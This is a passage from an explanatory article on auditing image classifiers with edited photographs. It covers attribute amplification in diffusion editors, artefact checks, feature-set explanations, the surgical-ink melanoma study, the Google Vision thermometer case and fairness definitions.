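The weight ω controls how strongly the picture follows the request c. With ω = 1, the program uses ε(c) unchanged, but the edit is often too faint, so people choose a larger weight. However, c describes the whole picture. If the edit is to make a young woman smile, c is "smiling, female, young", and a larger weight exaggerates all three features.

Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification. In their examples, editing a photograph to make a person smile also made them look older and added glasses. Kazimi and colleagues found that glasses consistently lower an age classifier's score for "young". An auditor who used Xia's editor to explain Kazimi's classifier could easily conclude that the classifier associates smiling with age, when it was responding to the glasses.

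Their remedy is to give each group of features its own weight:

ε = ε(∅) + Σₘ ωₘ(ε(cₘ) − ε(∅))

The program can then use a weight of 2.5 for "smiling" and 1 for "female" and "young". Someone has to decide in advance which features should change. If smiling affected another feature that the auditor wanted to change with it, that feature would belong in the group that should change.

To measure unintended change, Xia and colleagues train a separate classifier for each feature and test it on the edited pictures. They report its AUROC, which for sex is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. If an edit amplifies sex differences, making the men look more male and the women more female, the AUROC will rise even though the average "male" score may stay the same.

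On chest X-rays, strong guidance with a single weight changed patients' apparent sex and race when the program was supposed to change only an effusion. With separate weights, the AUROC for effusion rose by 18.8 points and the unintended change was 0.6 points. When the program changed the patient's sex, the unintended change was 10.7 points with a single weight and 0.6 with separate weights. Two earlier methods had unintended changes of 9.0 and 5.7 points.

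This test covers only the features for which someone has trained a classifier. Classifiers for sex and race, for example, might not reveal that an edit to the effusion also changed the picture's contrast. Xia and colleagues therefore also reverse each edit and compare the result with the original photograph. The two tests are useful mainly in combination, because an editor that changed nothing would pass the second one perfectly, and an editor that added glasses with every smile and removed both when reversing the edit might pass it too.

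*Causal-Adapter* (2026) describes a way to add causal relations between features to an existing diffusion model, and evaluates the edits in four ways. Effectiveness is whether the intended feature changed. Composition is how well the program reproduces a photograph when asked to change nothing. Realism is how much the edited pictures as a whole resemble real ones, and minimality is how little else changed. These are the results for celebrity faces on the last three measures, where lower numbers are better:

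| Method | Composition error | Realism error | Minimality error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.282 | 59.4 | 0.299 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 0.122 | 35.7 | 0.305 |
| Adversarial network | 0.276 | 27.9 | 0.304 |
| Causal-Adapter | 0.017 | 8.2 | 0.310 |
| Causal-Adapter, edits confined to one area | – | 5.2 | 0.301 |

Causal-Adapter produces by far the most realistic pictures, but when its edits aren't confined, it scores slightly worse than the older methods on minimality. A realistic picture can therefore still be a poor test of a single feature. Confining the edits improves minimality but reduces their effectiveness, which for baldness falls from 58.8 to 51.4 out of 100.

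Causal-Adapter also allows one feature to affect others, so changing a person's age can change their hair. In artificial pictures of a pendulum and its shadow, where the correct result is known, moving the light should move the shadow but not the pendulum. The error in the pendulum's angle was 0.035 with the causal relations and 0.183 without them. A wrong causal graph raised the error in the shadow's length from 0.051 to 0.104. But an auditor measuring the Causal Concept Effect of the light would have to keep the shadow where it was, even though no real photograph would look like that.

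### Artefacts and unfamiliar pictures

Even an edit that changes only the intended feature can mislead the auditor, because inpainting may leave a blur or a repeated texture that the classifier responds to instead of the missing beak. To rule this out, Russo and colleagues calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of pictures by the features that a neural network extracts from them. A distance of 0 would mean no difference. Between the original and edited photographs, it was 0.76 in one collection and 1.20 in another. They conclude that the drops in score come from the missing features, not from damage to the pictures.

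A low FID doesn't rule out artefacts that affect the classifiers. FID compares whole collections of pictures, so it can be low even if many of them have a small flaw. The removals reduced the classifiers' scores by about half on average but barely changed FID, so an artefact that also affects the scores may well barely change it too.

The auditor can check for artefacts more directly with the classifier itself:

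- Pass the photograph through the editor without requesting a change. Any difference in the classifier's score is due to the editor.
- Remove a patch of background with the same size and shape as the feature. If removing the wing lowers the score by 0.40 and removing the background patch lowers it by 0.15, a rough estimate for the wing is 0.25. This works only if the classifier does not use the background.
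- Repeat the edit with a different program. If the effect disappears, it probably came from the first program.

The first check resembles the composition test in *Causal-Adapter*, but it compares scores instead of pictures. A tiny difference between two pictures can change a prediction, which is why Goldwasser and Hooker modify a compressed representation of the picture instead of its pixels.

Even a flawless edit can produce a picture unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Kazimi and colleagues improved their face classifiers by training them on edited faces, but did not try this with birds because the edited birds did not look like real species. Removing a feature can be worse. If OCCAM erased a whole wren, the classifier of Sani and colleagues would still have to assign the picture of an empty perch to one of its nine groups.

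Changing one feature while holding the others fixed can make an image less realistic, as when a wren is given a gull's wings. When the simplest version of Causal-Adapter added a beard to a woman, it also made her face more masculine, apparently because it had learned to associate beards with men. The full version produced a bearded woman. That edit better isolates the effect of the beard, but the classifier has probably seen few such faces, so its response may be a poor guide to how it treats beards on men.

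Unedited photographs can help to show whether a feature or an editing artefact changed a prediction. To check that collars make "dog" more likely, an auditor could collect photographs of cats with and without collars and compare the classifier's mistakes on the two groups. This avoids editing artefacts, though other differences between the groups might affect the comparison. If no real photographs have the edited combination of features, the result of the edit still describes the classifier's behaviour, but on pictures that it may never receive in use.

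### Features that matter together

Removing one feature at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a classifier predicts "gull" whenever a photograph shows either a gull's beak or a gull's wings. If a photograph shows both, removing only the beak or only the wings leaves the label unchanged, so OCCAM might assign no effect to either.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for sets of features instead. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that is enough to keep the label, whatever happens to the other features. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the label. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would do. For a photograph that shows both the beak and the wings:

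| The classifier predicts "gull" if it sees | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Beak or wings | {beak}, {wings} | {beak, wings} |
| Beak and wings | {beak, wings} | {beak}, {wings} |

Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one, because otherwise removing the contrastive set would leave the label unchanged. One of the paper's search algorithms uses this fact to select the next set to try.

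Their method is not suitable for a black box because it divides the classifier into an encoder, which turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into a label. They translate the numbers into the representation used by CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space, so that a word such as "harbour" corresponds to a direction in that space. They erase some of the features in this representation, translate the result back and run the head on it. This avoids inpainting artefacts because they never produce an edited photograph, but the translation and the erasure can introduce other errors.

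Checking every combination would take too long, since just 20 features have more than a million combinations. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased feature never moves the prediction away from the original label, so a single run of the head is enough to check a set. They report evidence for this assumption in their models, but it fails for the earlier classifier that predicts "sparrow" for streaked birds in bright light and plain birds in dim light. Erasing both features from a streaked bird in bright light gives a plain bird in dim light, which the classifier still labels "sparrow". The algorithm would classify both features as unnecessary, although removing either one alone changes the label.

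To explain a type of prediction, such as all correctly classified ships, Canizales and colleagues count how many photographs each set of features explains. In most of the cases they studied, ten or fewer sets together explained every photograph, and sets of one or two features usually explained more photographs than larger sets did. This was easier because they had so many sets to choose from. For photographs of cars, one search found an average of about 548 abductive explanations per photograph with one method of erasing features and about 92 with another, so the explanation depends partly on how the program erases a feature.

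Some of the most common sets are also implausible. For satellite images of farmland, they include {fairy} and {coal}. For images of lakes or sea that the classifier mistook for forest, they include {smoke, rat, duck}. The classifier may be using some visual pattern that these words happen to match, or the translation into CLIP's representation may be introducing errors. Canizales and colleagues suspect the translation may be why the explanations for one type of network were less plausible than those for the others.

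An auditor of a black box could apply the same definitions to edited photographs. With six removable features, 63 edited versions of each photograph would cover every combination, so the auditor would not need the assumption about restoring features. For 200 photographs, this would take 12,600 edits and the same number of queries. The features would have to be separate parts of the picture, since removing "parrot" also removes "beak". The versions with the most features removed would also be the least like real photographs.

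## What the summary shows about the model and what it leaves out

Once the auditor has a causal graph, a list of average effects or a set of edited photographs, someone has to turn the results into claims that a hospital or a regulator can act on. Each of these common claims needs different evidence:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| "The model uses this feature" | Changing only the feature changes the output, or the graph has a definite edge from the feature to the prediction |
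| "It ignores that one" | Changing the feature leaves each output almost the same, in an audit that could have detected a difference |
| "Changing this would change the label" | Edits to the images in question, with a count of the labels that changed |
| "The model is unbiased" | A stated definition of bias, and tests on many images of the people concerned |
| "It will work elsewhere" | Tests on images from the new place |

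### "The model uses this feature"

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with gentian violet, a surgical ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affects a neural network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The network had European approval as a medical device, and its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 magnified images of skin.

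The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it. They also cropped the images to remove the ink. The counts in this table follow from the percentages they published:

| Images | Benign moles labelled melanoma | Specificity | Melanomas detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 17 of 107 | 84.1% | 22 of 23 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 58 of 107 | 45.8% | 23 of 23 | 0.922 |
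| Cropped | 3 of 107 | 97.2% | 23 of 23 | 0.993 |

Specificity is the percentage of benign moles that the network correctly labels benign. With ink on the skin, the network mislabelled 41 more benign moles. Differences between moles can't explain the increase, because each mole was photographed both with and without ink. Editing artefacts can't explain it either, because the ink was real. Two photographs of the same mole may differ slightly in angle or light, but such differences would hardly change 41 labels in the same direction.

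If cropping the images had only removed the ink, there should have been about 17 false alarms again, but there were 3. Cropping must therefore have changed something else that affects the network's predictions, perhaps the amount of surrounding skin. An auditor who compared only the marked and cropped images would have attributed 55 false alarms to the ink instead of 41.

AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen benign mole. It fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 with ink markings, so the network still ranked most marked melanomas above most marked moles. But the ink raised the scores enough that many benign moles crossed the fixed threshold for a melanoma label.

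Sani and colleagues cite this study as an example of an audit and note that the researchers could diagnose the problem because they had both versions of each image. A clinic's ordinary records would be much weaker evidence. Doctors tend to mark dangerous-looking moles in ink, so a mole's appearance influences both the ink and the prediction, and the two would be associated even if the network ignored the ink. An edge found in such records also shouldn't count as evidence about the classifier without the comparison with the true labels.

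Winkler and colleagues' heat maps also highlighted the ink. A heat map alone would have been less convincing. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a measuring ruler that recurs in the upper-right corner of images in a large skin-lesion collection. GradCAM++, a highlighting method, consistently marks the ruler because it responds strongly to sharp edges. The highlighting may therefore reflect this sensitivity to edges more than the classifier's use of the ruler.

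### An edge into a nine-valued label

For the bird classifier, "uses wing shape" leaves a lot open because the prediction can be any of nine groups. These invented figures show how replacing rounded wings with pointed ones might change the share of photographs that get each label:

| Label | Classifier P | Classifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| Tern | +0.30 | 0 |
| Gull | −0.30 | 0 |
| Warbler | 0 | +0.30 |
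| Vireo | 0 | −0.30 |
| Each of the other five | 0 | 0 |

FCI could return the same edge for both classifiers, since it tests only whether the mix of labels depends on wing shape. The edge doesn't show which groups are involved. The effect has no overall direction either, because when one label becomes more common, others become less common. There are 20 ways to replace one of the five wing shapes with another, and each could move a photograph from any of the nine labels to any of the other eight.

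The edge also does not show how features combine. The shape classifier predicts 1 only if it detects both bars, but a classifier that needed only one could have the same two edges. In the published simulation, about 42 per cent of images have a horizontal bar. Painting in a vertical bar changes the label in those images if the classifier needs both bars, and in the other 58 per cent if either bar is enough.

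An auditor who can edit photographs should publish a table of the labels before and after each change. Without edits, the auditor can run FCI separately for each label, using a column such as "tern or not". The nine columns can't go into one graph because they determine each other. If the classifier hasn't put a bird in any of the first eight groups, it must have put it in the ninth. Separate runs make it easier to detect a feature that matters for only one label, since a table of six wing-shape codes and two outcomes has 5 degrees of freedom, compared with 40 for all nine labels. But nine runs require more tests, which produce more false positives.

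### What happens inside the model

A feature can affect the model's computation without changing the label. The shape classifier detects circles and adds a little to its score when it finds one, but never enough to change the label. Its label therefore does not depend on circles, even though the model detects them.

Another program could check for a horizontal bar, then a vertical one, and never check for circles. If it returned the same label as the shape classifier for every image, no audit based on labels could distinguish the two.

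The difference matters if someone modifies the model. With only a horizontal bar in the image, the shape classifier's score is −0.265. Adding a circle raises it to −0.174, and adding a triangle raises it to −0.191. If the owner lowered the threshold from 0 to −0.2, adding either shape would change the label from 0 to 1. The other program has no such threshold, so an auditor who knew only the labels could not have predicted this.

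Yeh and colleagues describe a similar gap between behaviour and mechanism in a program that plays the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Researchers fitted symbolic rules to its behaviour using human-labelled features, such as whether a skull was on the left. Under these rules, the program did not attack because attacking with a skull on the left would have a cost of at least 500, compared with 20 for its actual plan. Even if such rules predict every move, the program might not contain anything that resembles them.

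### "It ignores that one"

An average effect of zero is poor evidence that a model ignores a feature. Suppose a classifier treats stripes as a sign of a sparrow when the bird is on the ground, and as a sign of something else when it is in flight:

| Position of the bird | Photographs | "Sparrow" score with plain wings | "Sparrow" score with striped wings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 500 | 0.35 | 0.65 | +0.30 |
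| In flight | 500 | 0.65 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the classifier predicts "sparrow" when the score is above 0.5, adding stripes reverses all 1,000 decisions, yet the average effect is 0.

Half of the scores are 0.35 and half are 0.65 whether the wings are striped or plain, so an auditor who compared a group of striped birds with a separate group of plain ones would find identical distributions, and adding more photographs to each group would not help. To see the effect, the auditor has to compare each photograph with its own edited version, or record whether each bird is in flight and analyse the birds in flight separately from the rest.

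For paired photographs, a simple remedy is to report the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, alongside the ordinary average. Here the average size is 0.30. However, random disturbances don't cancel out in this measure. If editing shifts the score at random with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average size will be about 0.04 even for a feature the classifier ignores. The auditor therefore needs to compare it with the average size of the change when photographs pass through the editor with no change requested.

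A weak test can also make a feature look irrelevant. Sani and colleagues write that FCI did not identify masses or nodules as important for the pneumonia classifier. The strength of this evidence depends on how many X-rays show these findings. Suppose only five X-rays showed a nodule, and the classifier predicted pneumonia for all five but for only about half of the whole sample. The chi-squared statistic would be about 5.1, below the 6.6 required for significance at the 0.01 level, so FCI would delete the edge between nodules and the prediction.

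An auditor can better support the claim by putting an upper limit on the effect. If an auditor edits a random sample of 100 photographs and no label changes, the edit could still change up to about 3 per cent of labels in the population, at 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 photographs and no changes, the limit is about 0.3 per cent. The sample of 100 therefore supports the claim that changing blue wings to yellow alters fewer than about 3 per cent of labels in photographs like these, but not the claim that wing colour has no effect.

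The auditor should also include a positive control, a change known to affect the output. If the audit misses that effect, its failure to find others means little. For the network that Winkler and colleagues tested, violet ink would be an obvious control when checking whether hair or rulers affect the output. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) applies this idea to skin images, using matched positive controls and edits made by diffusion models.

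### "Changing this would change the label"

In the earlier thermometer example, recolouring a dark-skinned hand changed the label from "gun" to "monocular". AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* dates this result to 3 April 2020 and describes the recolouring as a salmon-coloured overlay.

The experiment's one example is enough to show that the colour or texture of the hand affected the label for this picture, this overlay and the version of the service then in use. It doesn't show that skin colour was responsible, because the overlay also added a flat patch of colour. An equally flat dark overlay would have been a useful control. If it had also removed the "gun" label, the flatness would be the more likely cause. A dark overlay on a light-skinned hand would have tested the opposite change.

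One picture also doesn't show how often this happens. AlgorithmWatch explains that most computer vision systems had been trained on very few images of hand-held thermometers and could not label them correctly. The label "monocular" was also wrong. The service may have been choosing between several poor guesses with similar scores, in which case even a small change to the image could alter the label.

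Google then adjusted its confidence scores, and by 6 April the service no longer returned "gun" for the picture. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, the service now displays that label only when it is highly certain. Such a fix can remove the visible effect without changing how the model responds to skin colour. If the score for "gun" is 0.60 with dark skin and 0.45 with light skin, a threshold of 0.5 gives the label only to the dark-skinned version. A threshold of 0.8 gives it to neither, but the scores still differ by 0.15. If another picture scored 0.85 with dark skin and 0.70 with light skin, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would remove the label only from the light-skinned version.

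*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) starts from the label instead of a named feature, and searches for a small change that would turn a "healthy" image into a "diseased" one. Its program finds similar images, takes the pixel values that earlier analysis identified as causes of their labels, and inserts them into the healthy image while querying the classifier. The paper argues that the result need not be clinically plausible, because an audit examines the classifier's decision, not the disease. That is reasonable if the question is where the classifier's label changes from healthy to diseased. But an image that no patient could produce is not much help to a hospital that wants to know how the labels would change for patients with a particular condition.

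How often a change would alter the label depends on the images as well as the model. Painting a vertical bar into the shape classifier's images changes the label only where there is already a horizontal bar. Assuming perfect detection, the average effect is therefore equal to the share of images with a horizontal bar:

| Images with a horizontal bar | Average effect of a vertical bar |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 |
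| 42% (the published simulation) | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

The classifier is the same in every row. In a collection without horizontal bars, a vertical bar would have no effect, and a causal graph learned from that collection should have no edge between the vertical bar and the prediction. An average effect or an edge therefore describes the model on a particular population of images.

The ink in the melanoma study behaves similarly. It raised the share of benign moles labeled "melanoma" by 38 percentage points, but the share of melanomas given that label by only 4 points, because the network had already detected 22 of the 23. Over all 130 lesions, the increase was 32 points. If half of the lesions had been melanomas, the same two effects would have averaged 21 points.

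### "The model is unbiased"

Google denied that its service was systemically biased and told AlgorithmWatch that the service had mislabelled some objects as firearms "across a range of skin tones". Agathe Balayn, who was studying bias in automated systems at Delft University of Technology, tested several images and thought this might be "a case of inaccuracy without a statistical bias". She added that nobody could say the system was biased without more rigorous testing. Showing that it was unbiased would also require such testing, because mistakes can occur with every skin tone and still be far more common with some.

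A more rigorous test would use a few hundred pictures of hands holding harmless objects, each in a light-skinned and a dark-skinned version. Both versions would probably get the same label in most pairs. In 12 pairs, say, only one version might be labelled "gun", and in 10 of those it might be the dark one. If skin tone made no difference to which version got the label, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. A single pair with different labels is almost no evidence of bias in either direction, because an unbiased but erratic service could also label the two versions differently.

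*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) is a recent audit of this kind, though it tests models that rate how appealing a picture is rather than classifiers. It changes the lightness of the skin directly in the pixels, because asking an image generator for a person with different skin would also change the composition, lighting and pose. The asymmetry in the ratings was −0.211 for faces from SDXL, an image generator, but +0.032 for real photographs. Picking the highest-rated of several pictures shifted skin tone by 26.1 degrees on a standard scale for generated faces, and by a non-significant 0.2 degrees for real ones. An auditor who had tested only generated faces would have reported a strong preference that almost disappears in real photographs.

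Skin lightness is also only part of what people mean by racial bias. The paper cites earlier researchers who decided against using skin tone to represent demographic groups, partly because it leaves out attributes such as hair texture, so a classifier could pass a test of skin lightness and still respond to hair.

Even with perfect edits, whether a classifier is biased depends on the definition of bias. Counterfactual fairness requires the prediction to stay the same when a protected attribute such as sex is changed and everything else is fixed. One common form of group fairness requires the classifier to give a label equally often to each group. For example, a classifier might label people "attractive" if and only if they have long hair, in a collection where 80 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men do. It passes the counterfactual test because editing a person's sex without changing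 their hair doesn't change the label, but it fails the group test because women get the label four times as often as men.

*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) includes an experiment that measures how often a prediction changes when a diffusion model lengthens or shortens the hair in celebrity photographs. The experimenters marked the area to edit by hand in 160 photographs, 40 for each combination of label and protected attribute. They assume that hair length correlates with the protected attribute, sex, but is not caused by it. Someone who thinks that social expectations about men and women affect how they wear their hair might reject this assumption and count an effect of hair as part of the effect of sex. Editing photographs cannot settle this disagreement, so an auditor who reports that a classifier is unbiased should state what counts as a change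 of sex.

### "It will work elsewhere"

High accuracy on a familiar collection is weak evidence for this claim. *CAMEO* recounts a study in which Bissoto and colleagues found that skin-lesion classifiers stayed accurate even when the lesion was removed from the image. Rulers, ink, hair and the borders of the frame apparently contained enough information to classify the images. These clues may be missing or misleading at a clinic that uses no rulers and marks different moles. The study doesn't prove that a classifier ignores the lesion when it is present.

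The results of an audit can help to predict what will happen there. If a clinic marks a share m of its benign moles, and is otherwise like the one in the melanoma study, the network's specificity should be about

84.1% − 38.3% × m

This gives 84.1 per cent if the clinic marks no moles and about 76 per cent if it marks one benign mole in five. The calculation assumes that the moles doctors mark are no harder to classify than the rest, which is doubtful because doctors are more likely to mark a mole that looks dangerous. With enough images, the auditor could measure the ink's effect separately for moles that look harmless and those that look suspicious, then weight the results by how common each kind is at the new clinic.

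This reweighting requires the auditor to have recorded whatever makes the effect larger or smaller. For the shape classifier, an auditor who had recorded horizontal bars could calculate the effect of vertical bars in a new collection from its share of horizontal bars. Without those records, the auditor would have only the average of 0.42 and no way to know that the effect in the new collection is 0.10.

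The model may change as well. Google altered its service within three days of the thermometer experiment, so an audit from 3 April would have been out of date by 6 April. Before relying on an old audit, a hospital should check that it is using the same version of the model with the same threshold, and then test the model on a sample of its own images with confirmed diagnoses. The test would show how many melanomas the model misses there, and the hospital could use the audit's list of features to look for the reason.
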